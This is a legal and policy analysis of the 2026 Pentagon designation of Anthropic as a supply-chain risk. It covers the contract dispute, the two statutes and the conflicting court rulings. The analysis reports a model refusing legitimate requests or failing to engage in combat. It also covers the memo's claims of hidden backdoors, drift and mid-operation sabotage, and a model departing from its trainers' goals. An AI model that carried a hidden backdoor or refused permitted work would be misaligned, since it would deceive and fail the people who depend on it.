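# Security Threat or Policy Disagreement: Judging Government Risk Labels on AI Developers

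## What happened between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supply-chain risk is the risk that someone will use a product the government buys to spy on, disrupt or manipulate government systems. Two US statutes let the defense secretary respond to such a risk by shutting a supplier out of military work. The formal finding and the exclusion that follows are together called a designation. According to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026), the government usually designates only companies from adversarial countries, such as the Chinese technology company Huawei. On March 3, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic, an American AI company whose models the US military was using.

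The label arose from a contract dispute. Anthropic had refused to let the US Department of Defense, which the administration and the court papers call the Department of War, use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Hegseth treated the refusal as a danger to national security. Anthropic called the label unlawful retaliation and sued. By the end of September, two federal courts had reached opposite results on the same events, and in late November Anthropic was still asking for another hearing.

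Whether the label reflected a security threat or a disagreement over terms depends on how the technology reaches the military, what the contract prohibited, and who did what in what order.

### What the Pentagon was using

Anthropic's main product, Claude, is a large language model. Training on enormous amounts of text adjusts the numbers inside it until it has learned the patterns of language well enough to answer questions, summarize documents or write code. When connected to other software, it can also carry out tasks with little supervision. Because its makers don't write its answers in advance, they cannot fully predict what it will do. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the two cases, explained in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that a model can depart from its trainers' goals or reproduce mistakes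 in its training data. These risks increase when the model acts on its own.

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, Anthropic's versions of Claude for national security customers, through other contractors' platforms. Judge Lin's order describes how the models are delivered. Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or to its main contractor. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test it with prompts that imitate real work, and compare its answers with a baseline and with human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. Once the Pentagon approves and deploys the model, it does not change. Anthropic cannot see what users type into it, and changing its behavior requires training a new model, which goes through testing again.

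Usage restrictions, by contrast, are contract terms in which an AI developer forbids certain uses of its model. The commercial version of Claude has other protections, including software that can detect harmful requests and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which scores prompts for risk but cannot intervene and does not report the scores to Anthropic. The usage policy binds the customer by contract, and Judge Lin found that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it on Pentagon systems.

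Pentagon users already had a looser policy than the public. By January 2026 it allowed them to analyze foreign intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and do some kinds of intelligence collection. The two remaining prohibitions were on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and kills people without a human making the decision.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the prohibition on surveillance by arguing that AI makes possible things that existing law was never written to address, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. He defended the prohibition on autonomous weapons by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for a task in which mistakes kill people.

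Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's chief negotiator, replied that federal law and Pentagon policy already bar both uses. "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing," he told CBS News, according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*. His position reflects a serious argument about authority, that elected officials and the officers under them, not a software vendor, are accountable for how the country fights.

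If Michael was right about the law, though, the two prohibitions barely restricted the Pentagon, and the dispute was only over who decides. There is some evidence that more was at stake in practice. One unnamed source told Axios that the last deal Michael offered would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of data on Americans, including location, web browsing and financial records bought from data brokers. Buying such records can be legal, so if the account is accurate, an "all lawful uses" clause would have allowed what Anthropic's wording prohibited.

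### From the first contracts to the ultimatum

Before the dispute, the Pentagon appeared to trust Anthropic. Its counterintelligence and security agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025, Claude received the highest level of federal cloud security certification for unclassified and controlled information. In July, the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The contract terms included the two prohibitions throughout.

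In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform. The Pentagon now wanted to replace every usage restriction with an "all lawful uses" clause, which would let it and its contractors use Claude in any way the law permits. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. From December 4, Amodei and Michael traded emails and draft contract language. Judge Lin later described these exchanges as consistently respectful. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

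On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum that required "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services, which turned a negotiating position into department policy. The argument also became public. Amodei published an essay that month calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and gave an interview to the *New York Times* on February 12. News reports carried both sides' complaints, and some quoted Hegseth's remark that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars."

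Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. According to the undisputed account of Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but added that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses." If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security, and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. On February 26, Amodei replied publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

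### The posts and the designations

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social, ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately but giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that the Pentagon would designate the company. He also forbade any business that works with the US military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even if it was unrelated to defense. According to Axios, Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal at about the same time.

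Agencies complied within hours or days. The General Services Administration, the government's central buying agency, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service that Friday, and the Treasury announced the following Monday that it was ending all use. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, so agencies were dropping Claude in the first days of a war in which the military was using it.

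The formal paperwork came after the announcement. On March 2 Michael signed a four-page memorandum, the Michael memo, which gave the Pentagon's reasons for the designation. On March 3 Hegseth made the designations, one under each statute:

- Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems because of what an "adversary" may do.
- Section 4713 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) belongs to the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, or FASCSA, and covers what "any person" may do.

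Anthropic received notice of the label on March 4. The next day the Pentagon announced that it was "effective immediately", according to Fortune's *pentagon officially defines anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Judge Lin dated that order March 5, but according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals court dated it March 6.

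The formal designations were narrower than the posts. Section 3252 covers purchases for national security systems, and neither statute was the basis for the president's order to civilian agencies. Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic went further still. The lawfulness of each measure is therefore a separate question.

### Two courts

On March 9 Anthropic filed two lawsuits. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that, by law, challenges to a FASCSA exclusion go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The rest of the dispute went to a trial court in San Francisco, before Judge Lin, so the same events came before different judges under different statutes.

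Judge Lin acted first, issuing a preliminary injunction on March 26. This temporary order stopped the government from carrying out the president's directive, Hegseth's directive and the Section 3252 designation, but left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier by lawful means. By then more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic in alarm. The company estimated that the measures together would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its defense-related revenue and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue.

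The D.C. Circuit weighed the harms differently and on April 8 refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while the case went on. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets vital AI technology during a war. So from April onward, the Section 4713 designation was in effect while the other was suspended. The court did agree to expedite the case and heard argument on May 19. In June it added a second petition from Anthropic to the case.

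In the same month, the government used export controls to restrict two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in a dispute unrelated to the supply-chain label. It feared that users could get around the models' safeguards. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reported that the government lifted the restrictions a few weeks later, once the two sides had agreed on guardrails.

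On August 27, 2026, Judge Lin issued a final judgment against the government on nearly every claim (the California ruling), holding that it had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied the company a hearing, and exceeded its authority under Section 3252. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation 2–1 (the D.C. Circuit ruling). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon "had ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude presented a national security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

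Meanwhile the Pentagon was still using Claude. Hegseth's six-month limit ran out at the end of August. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that on September 11 officials were planning to have all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. On October 5 the department confirmed that it had stopped using them. *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, a summary of a BBC story by the Polish broadcaster TVN24, reports that people familiar with the matter said staff had used Claude for research, analysis and intelligence until the week before, and that it had supported operations against Iran. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for sorting intelligence, where it and other models helped analysts pick out possible targets. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon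 official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that Claude was hard to remove quickly because it was so deeply integrated.

### Which bans are in force

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government urged the court on November 18 to refuse, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, as Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported. Two days later the court had still not decided. The position in late November 2026 was this:

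| Measure | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Section 4713 designation: no Claude in Pentagon systems or in contractors' work for the Pentagon | In force; rehearing request pending |
| Section 3252 designation: no Anthropic products in purchases for national security systems | Void since August 27 |
| Hegseth's order that military contractors end all business with Anthropic | Void since August 27 |
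| President's order that every agency stop using Anthropic | Agencies may not carry it out; nine agencies' orders void |
| An agency's ordinary choice to buy from another company | Always lawful, and untouched by either court |

Under the surviving ban, a company whose federal contract contains the FASCSA clauses may have to find out where it uses Anthropic's products in government work, report that use, and stop if the Pentagon tells it to, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Whether this covers back-office tasks, such as drafting letters in the accounting department with Claude, depends on the contract. The ban does not cover a contractor's purely commercial business.

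Either ruling could still change. The government had 60 days to appeal the California judgment, but an appeal does not by itself suspend an injunction, and Judge Lin had refused even a seven-day pause (National Law Review, *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"*, 2026). In Washington, requests for rehearing usually fail, but this one has better odds than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings favorable to the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

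### Three suppliers who could get the same label

On November 20, Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. According to the transcript in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he explained that the company's terms of service kept the Pentagon from doing things it needed to do. His March 2 memo had defended the same label by describing a different and much more serious danger. In it he called Anthropic "a hostile party" and wrote that the company could try to disable Claude or alter its behavior during military operations.

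The March charge is about sabotage, which means deliberate harm such as planting a hidden function, leaking data, or shutting a system down at the worst moment. Such a charge against a supplier should rest on evidence that it has the technical means to do these things and some reason to do them.

An unreliable supplier can do as much damage unintentionally. A model may misread an order or refuse a legitimate request, or its maker may withdraw from the market. At the May 19 hearing, Judge Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work," and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. These concerns are reasonable, but they apply to every large language model, and in the California case the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect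 than its competitors. Unpredictability is a good reason to be careful with AI in combat, but it does not explain why the government labeled one developer a supply risk while giving contracts to others.

The better version of the reliability argument is specific to Anthropic. Thayer (2026) makes it in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the president. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor supplying something the military depends on while reserving control over lawful uses of it. A commander who depends on such a vendor has to plan around needing its permission.

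The dispute Michael described on CNBC is a disagreement about contract terms. Anthropic is willing to sell, its product works, and the Pentagon wants to use it in ways the contract forbids. Michael's examples, battlefield management and weapons development, sound much broader than the two prohibitions in the court record. A buyer in this kind of disagreement usually buys from someone else, and both courts agreed the Pentagon could do so.

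In practice the three overlap, because a single fact can count toward all of them. Anthropic's refusal of the "all lawful uses" clause is a disagreement. It is also a gap in supply for an officer who needs the forbidden use tomorrow. The government argued in court that a company with such strong moral objections might secretly build them into its next model, which would be sabotage. That claim needs separate evidence, even though a real saboteur might well pose as a principled objector first, because most suppliers who object to a contract term never tamper with anything.

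Otherwise the category has no obvious limit. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ask whether a logistics company is a supply-chain risk if it will not send its staff into a war zone without enough protection, or whether a cloud provider is one if it threatens to cut off a government customer that has not paid. Either company could seriously disrupt a military operation, but few people would call it a saboteur.

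Each possibility therefore needs a separate test. Anthropic's access to a model already running on a Pentagon network matters a great deal to the charge of sabotage, but hardly at all to whether its contract terms were acceptable. Past failures and refusals bear on reliability. The announcement came on February 27 and the written reasons on March 2, and that order bears on whether the Pentagon believed its own charge. A buyer who dislikes the terms can decline the contract, and one who doubts the product can test it more thoroughly or keep a second supplier ready. Ordering every contractor to remove the product from its Pentagon work is a response proportionate to the sabotage charge.

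## What the law requires before a supplier is labelled a risk

A defense secretary can bar a company from military work only under a power granted by Congress, and each grant defines the danger and lists the steps to follow. Judging a risk label therefore starts with finding the legal authority behind it. The two social media posts of February 27 cited no authority, but the designations of March 3 cited two. Michael's changing explanations raised the question of whether the Pentagon must fear sabotage before it excludes a supplier or whether an unwelcome restriction is enough, and the two authorities differ on this.

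### Two definitions of one phrase

In 2010, Congress gave the defense secretary power to exclude dangerous sources because it worried that a globalized technology industry had left the military open to attack through the products it bought, according to Judge Lin's account in the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Congress wrote that power into the U.S. Code as Section 3252 in August 2018. That December it passed FASCSA, whose Section 4713 gives a similar power to the head of every executive agency.

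The U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, which is the text of Section 3252, and the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts § 4713* compare as follows:

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may exclude a supplier | The secretaries of Defense, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force | The head of any executive agency |
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
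| Acts | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Effects | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Products | National security systems | Nearly all information technology, and the data on it |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary; nothing less intrusive is reasonably available | The same, plus the range of purchases affected |
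| Advance warning to the supplier | None | Notice and 30 days to reply, except in urgent cases |
| Notice to Congress | Yes | Yes |
| Court | Ordinary federal courts | D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days |
| End date | None | December 31, 2033 |

Congress did not define "adversary". The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for applying the law described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements", and the last item could include a domestic enemy. A company is not exempt just because it is American. The adversary also need not be the supplier. If a foreign spy service slipped a hidden function into chips from an honest factory, the Pentagon could exclude the factory without accusing its owners of anything. Michael's memo made the harder claim that Anthropic itself was the hostile party.

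The phrase "any person" in Section 4713 removes that difficulty because it covers a criminal, a resentful employee or the supplier's own management, whatever their nationality or loyalties. Congress also barred agencies from excluding an otherwise qualified source solely because of foreign ownership, which suggests that it was more concerned with conduct than with nationality.

Although one statute covers a wider class of people, the two list nearly the same acts. Both lists begin with sabotage and maliciously introducing an unwanted function, and section 4713 adds the theft of data. Each list ends with a catch-all verb, "subvert" in one and "manipulate" in the other. To subvert a system is to undermine it. To manipulate a system can mean to tamper with it, but it can also mean simply to operate it, as a pilot manipulates the controls of an aircraft. Much of the D.C. Circuit case depended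 on which meaning of "manipulate" applied.

The statutes also cover different products. A national security system is one that the government uses for purposes such as intelligence, commanding forces or operating a weapon. Section 3252 covers those systems and technology bought to put inside them, but not equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally. According to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, the government conceded that this scope is narrow enough for a contractor to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, under a general license to write software for a national security system without violating the Section 3252 designation. Section 4713 is much broader. Its "covered articles" include cloud services, telecommunications equipment, the processing of sensitive unclassified information, and any device or service with information technology embedded in it.

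Neither statute could support everything the administration announced. Judge Lin found nothing in Section 3252 that lets the secretary bar a company from other agencies, or order contractors to cut ties with it in work unrelated to the covered systems. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, considered whether FASCSA could authorize the president's government-wide order. The act allows such a ban, but the secretary of homeland security and the director of national intelligence would each have had to issue an exclusion order alongside the defense secretary, after an interagency process and 30 days' notice to Anthropic. None of that appeared to have happened.

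### The steps before an exclusion

Section 3252 requires the secretary to consult procurement officials or others with relevant knowledge and then put the two findings in writing. The notice to Congress must summarize the risk assessment and discuss the milder measures the Pentagon considered and why they would not work.

Until December 2024, when Congress removed the requirement, the secretary also needed a joint recommendation from the acquisition chief and the chief information officer, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence and security. Judge Lin pointed out that the Pentagon's own procurement regulations still call for an assessment from that under secretary. In Anthropic's case, the acquisition chief and the chief information officer jointly recommended the designation, relying on the chief information officer's risk analysis, and attached the memo by Michael,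 who is responsible for research and engineering. The government conceded procedural errors in the Section 3252 designation, and Judge Lin held that they were not harmless.

Section 4713 gives the supplier a chance to respond before the decision. The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer must jointly recommend action against a "significant" risk. The agency then tells the supplier, in confidence, that it is considering such a recommendation and, as far as security allows, explains the basis for it. The supplier has 30 days to respond. The agency head may make the required findings and exclude the company only after considering any response and consulting the chief information security officer. The agency head must then review the decision every year.

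When there is an urgent national security interest, an agency may decide first, act on the decision within 60 days, and hear the supplier as soon as practicable after dealing with the emergency. Hegseth invoked this exception, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) said it received a notice on March 4 but did not receive the determination itself, dated March 3, until March 19, ten days after it went to court. The two courts disagreed about whether the government had treated the company fairly, which is a separate issue from what the statutes mean.

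Under the exception for urgent cases, a supplier's best chance to correct a mistaken belief about its technology comes when customers are already leaving, rather than before the exclusion as it ordinarily would. It therefore matters a great deal whether the emergency was real.

### Where a company can challenge the label

Under section 1327 of Title 41, a companion provision reproduced by FindLaw, a supplier excluded under Section 4713 has 60 days from notice to petition the D.C. Circuit. No other court may review the exclusion. The court must strike down an exclusion it finds arbitrary or capricious, unconstitutional, or beyond the agency's legal power, among other grounds listed in the U.S. Code's *Title 41*.

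Because of this arrangement, no other appeals court can read Section 4713 differently and create the kind of conflict that often leads the Supreme Court to take a case. Only the full D.C. Circuit, the Supreme Court or Congress can correct a mistake by a three-judge panel. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer put it, the government only had to win once, because Anthropic's victory in California could not lift the Section 4713 designation.

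Section 3252 does not send challenges to a special court, so Anthropic sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies, which has a similar test for arbitrary decisions. Section 3252 also gives the secretary an unusual power to limit disclosure of the reasons for an exclusion. If the secretary formally does so, after finding that disclosure would be more dangerous than withholding the reasons, Congress has barred review of that action in a bid protest or in any federal court. Secrecy did not decide this case, because the government submitted its record and Judge Lin ruled on it, but a future supplier might be unable to get review.

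### Judge Lin on "adversary"

Judge Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in Section 3252. She read the statute as covering acts that a hostile party hides from its victim. Anthropic had openly stated its two prohibitions, written them into contracts and defended them in emails and meetings with the officials who objected to them. According to the National Law Review's summary, she held that the definition did not cover a company's good-faith enforcement of its contract terms.

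She had signaled this view in March. In the preliminary ruling excerpted in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, she reasoned that Anthropic's open defense of its limits gave the Pentagon no good grounds to suspect the company of future sabotage.

The statute's history and structure support Judge Lin's reading. "Subvert" means to undermine, and the 2012 instructions list spies and terrorists. Section 3252 also lacks the hearing procedures that normally protect a contractor when the government wants to suspend it or bar it from federal work. She explained their absence by reasoning that most hostile adversaries are foreign and have no due process rights. If Congress had expected the Pentagon to use this power on American companies during contract negotiations, it would be hard to explain why it left out a hearing.

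Openness is not a complete defense, however. A supplier that openly threatened to disable a weapon in wartime would surely be a danger. The government's better argument was that a company with such strong objections might secretly build them into its next model. Judge Lin did not deny that this could happen, but she required some reason beyond the objection itself to think that it would, and found none.

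In the California case, Judge Lin ruled on the definition of "adversary" and also held that the designation was arbitrary, that the government's procedural errors mattered, and that the government had violated the Constitution. An appeals court that disagreed with her about that definition would still have to address each of the other holdings before it could reinstate the label.

### The D.C. Circuit on "manipulate"

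In his opinion for the D.C. Circuit, Judge Katsas started by describing how Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which the company does not dispute. Anthropic has blocked the model from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude on a "constitution", a set of written principles such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy and political freedom, meant to guide the model where no specific rule applies.

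The majority then reasoned in three steps. First, training a restriction into a model changes its design and operation, which is "manipulating" them in the ordinary sense. Second, the change denies the user a function. Third, the supplier's motive does not matter, because "manipulate" does not always imply bad intent and appears in both halves of the definition, once for the act and once for its effect. According to the National Law Review, the court emphasized what a supplier does to a product's function, not why. Hegseth had made no finding of malice, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted, and this reading did not require one.

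The majority then applied the definition to combat. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its contract terms through Claude's training, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defense system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He also cited government requests that Claude had refused and a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation.

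There is a good practical case for this reading. An air defense battery may fail to fire because a spy planted a flaw in its software or because its maker believed the software should not fire, and the crew is equally exposed in both cases. It would be odd for a law meant to keep government systems working to cover only the first failure.

The drafting history also supports the majority. Congress passed FASCSA four months after it had put an earlier definition into the code, but it did not reuse that definition's words "adversary" and "subvert". Courts generally assume that a legislature that changes its wording intends a different meaning.

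But the argument from history is stronger for "any person" than for "manipulate". Congress could sensibly extend the statute to every kind of wrongdoer and still require wrongdoing. Under an old legal rule, a general phrase at the end of a list like this one covers only things of the same sort as the items before it. A sign that bans "cars, trucks, motorcycles and other vehicles" probably doesn't ban baby carriages. Anthropic argued along these lines that "sabotage" and "maliciously" affect the meaning of the whole definition, but the majority disagreed.

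The word "maliciously" is a particular problem for the majority's reading. If a supplier can manipulate a product with good intentions, then anyone who introduces an unwanted function, for whatever reason, has already manipulated the product's design, and Congress had no need to write "maliciously." The majority's best reply is that Congress attached the word to only one verb, and that "extract data" includes no mention of motive either. Neither argument is decisive, which is one reason to look at what Congress was trying to do.

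Judge Henderson, dissenting, concluded that the majority had read the statute too broadly. In her view, Congress enacted FASCSA to protect government systems against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. The law, she wrote, does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as the kind of risk that permits exclusion, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary has Henderson arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition, but it evidently omits a "not", since her own words argue the reverse.

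Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, made a similar criticism two days after Anthropic asked the full court to take the case. Frazier wrote that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words indicate that it had different threats in mind. Although a dictionary can show that "manipulate" has an innocent sense, it can't show which sense Congress meant in a list that begins with sabotage.

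### How much weight the Pentagon's judgment gets

Judges reviewing a security decision give some weight to the government's judgment instead of relying only on their own. This deference is strongest for predictions about danger, because judges have no intelligence staff and are not accountable for the outcome of a war. It is weakest on the meaning of a statute, which federal judges have had to decide for themselves since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, even when the agency's reading is plausible.

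The D.C. Circuit's order of April 8 shows how strong deference can be. Anthropic had asked for a stay, a temporary suspension of the Section 4713 designation until the court decided the case. It cited the losses it expected and argued that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by forbidding contractors to use Claude in Pentagon work while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it to the Pentagon for up to six months.

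The judges were unwilling to manage military supply "during an active military conflict" and concluded that the "equitable balance here cuts in favor of the government", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

The order compared the harm of acting early with the harm of waiting, and did not settle what "supply-chain risk" means. In the text quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges identified Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation and did not mention suspected tampering. All three judges issued the order, including Henderson, who rejected the majority's reading of the statute five months later. A judge can hesitate to interfere with military supply during a war and still insist that the Pentagon follow the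 statute.

By September the question was whether the designation was lawful. The majority concluded that Hegseth had acted within his authority because weighing the risks of a new technology was part of his responsibility. The court deferred to his prediction, requiring only that a defense secretary could reasonably worry that Claude would fail in combat, not that it would actually fail.

Judge Lin accepted the same principle and wrote that the government "is certainly owed deference on weighty issues of national security." She disagreed with the D.C. Circuit about whether there was a judgment to defer to. She found that officials' words and conduct contradicted the fear of sabotage they described in court, and that the whole rationale came from a single four-page memo. On her approach, courts defer to a security judgment that an official actually made, even a debatable one, but not when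 the evidence points to some other reason for the decision.

### What explains the split

The judges may be part of the reason the two results differed, but the two courts were also applying different statutes. The Washington Examiner noted that President Trump had appointed both Katsas and Rao, and that both had leaned toward national security concerns in the past. But Henderson, whom George H. W. Bush appointed, dissented.

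One way to separate the causes of the different rulings is to imagine that the courts had exchanged statutes. Under Section 3252, which the majority itself distinguished as the narrower law, Katsas and Rao would have needed an adversary and an act of subversion. Even with generous deference, it is far from clear that they would have found that a contract dispute made Anthropic an adversary. The two rulings can therefore both be right on the definition, because a company might fail to be an "adversary" who may "subvert" a system and still be a "person" who may "manipulate" one.

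If Judge Lin had been applying Section 4713, she would have had to choose between Henderson's reading and Katsas's. Anthropic would have won on the definition under Henderson's reading, and it would probably have won under Katsas's too, because Judge Lin's findings about retaliation and the missing hearing do not depend on either statute's wording. The courts do conflict over why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. Katsas wrote that it did so because the company refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, while Judge Lin held that it was punishing the company for its speech. The difference between "adversary" and "any person" cannot reconcile those findings.

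Judge Lin called the government's record "slim", while the majority found "ample support". Some of that gap comes from deference, but a good part comes from what the government had to prove under each statute. Judge Lin read Section 3252 as requiring the Pentagon to have grounds to expect covert interference. Under the majority's reading of Section 4713, the central fact was that Anthropic trains restrictions into its models. Anthropic says this openly, so the government needed little evidence to prove it.

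### Who else "any person" could cover

Read alone, the phrases "any person" and "otherwise manipulate" seem to cover any supplier that limits what its product will do, since neither requires malice. Applying them to particular suppliers shows what the statute does not cover.

A vendor that forbids certain uses in its contract, but whose product would perform them if asked, has not manipulated the product. The definition requires an act on the design, operation or some other stage in the life of an information technology product, and a contract term is not such an act. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's hypothetical logistics company, which refuses to send its staff into a war zone without protection, also falls outside the definition because its refusal may ruin a military operation but does not interfere with any technology.

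A cloud provider that can switch off a customer's account comes closer to fitting the majority's description, since cutting off service would deny the use of a covered article. So does a software company whose program stops working when a license expires, or one that blocks its product in certain countries. If motive is irrelevant, these ordinary commercial controls look like manipulation too. Companies that train AI models plainly fit the description, because refusing some requests is part of how they design the product. Claude's refusal to help build a biological weapon fits it as well as any restriction the Pentagon complained about, although a defense secretary is unlikely to object to that refusal.

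These cases involve a disagreement about what counts as the product's proper function. If the standard is the product that the supplier described and the buyer accepted, an openly restricted model works as designed and nobody has manipulated it, but if the standard is what the buyer needs, any restriction that gets in the way is a defect. Katsas leaned toward the second standard when he wrote of the Pentagon's uncertainty about whether Claude would perform "as needed and intended". That standard changes with the buyer's needs. Anthropic's two prohibitions had been in its Pentagon terms throughout, and they became a security problem only after the Pentagon decided that it wanted no restrictions.

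The ruling has limits, most of them outside the definition. An agency head must find that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available, so a trivial restriction on an unimportant program should not qualify. The majority tied its reasoning to defense systems, refusals that had already happened and a dispute about a live operation. It also distinguished a company's refusal to accept an essential contract term from its advocacy of AI regulation, which implies that a supplier's political views alone cannot justify the label.

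These constraints are real, but weaker than a narrow definition would be. Judges decide for themselves what a statute means, but they tend to accept the official's view on whether an exclusion is necessary, and more readily in wartime. The protection has moved from the first question to the second. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warned that the ruling could turn a tool for hostile or compromised suppliers into one for use against domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with the government's operational needs. Henderson put the contractor's position more bluntly: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

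Even the safest of these suppliers, the one whose restrictions exist only in its contract, could be labelled a risk. The statute covers what a person "may" do, and the majority relied on Anthropic being "willing and able" to train its contract terms into a model. Nearly every AI developer is able to do that with its next model, and an agency can treat firm contract terms as evidence that the developer is willing. Technical evidence can show whether a developer could do the same, unnoticed, to a model the military already uses.

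## Whether the supplier could do the harm alleged

The evidence in the California case indicates that Anthropic could not access a model the Pentagon was already running, so it could not have switched Claude off or changed it during an operation. Like any AI developer, it could in principle hide unwanted behavior in a model before delivering it. It also trains Claude to refuse certain requests. The government has relied on all three possibilities at different times, and the evidence for them ranges from almost none to Anthropic's own public statements.

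Michael's memo of March 2 combined several different claims. It charged that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and warned that the model might "drift", getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". Checking claims like these means asking what the supplier would need access to, and when.

### Interference with a model already in use

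Most people use AI models that run on someone else's computers. Each question travels over the internet to a data center, and whoever controls the service can close an account or block a request. A supplier can keep similar control over software on a customer's own machines if the program must check in with the supplier's server before it runs. The supplier needs a live connection to use either kind of control.

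The Pentagon received Claude Gov as a finished model. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, stated in a declaration that the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it is in place.

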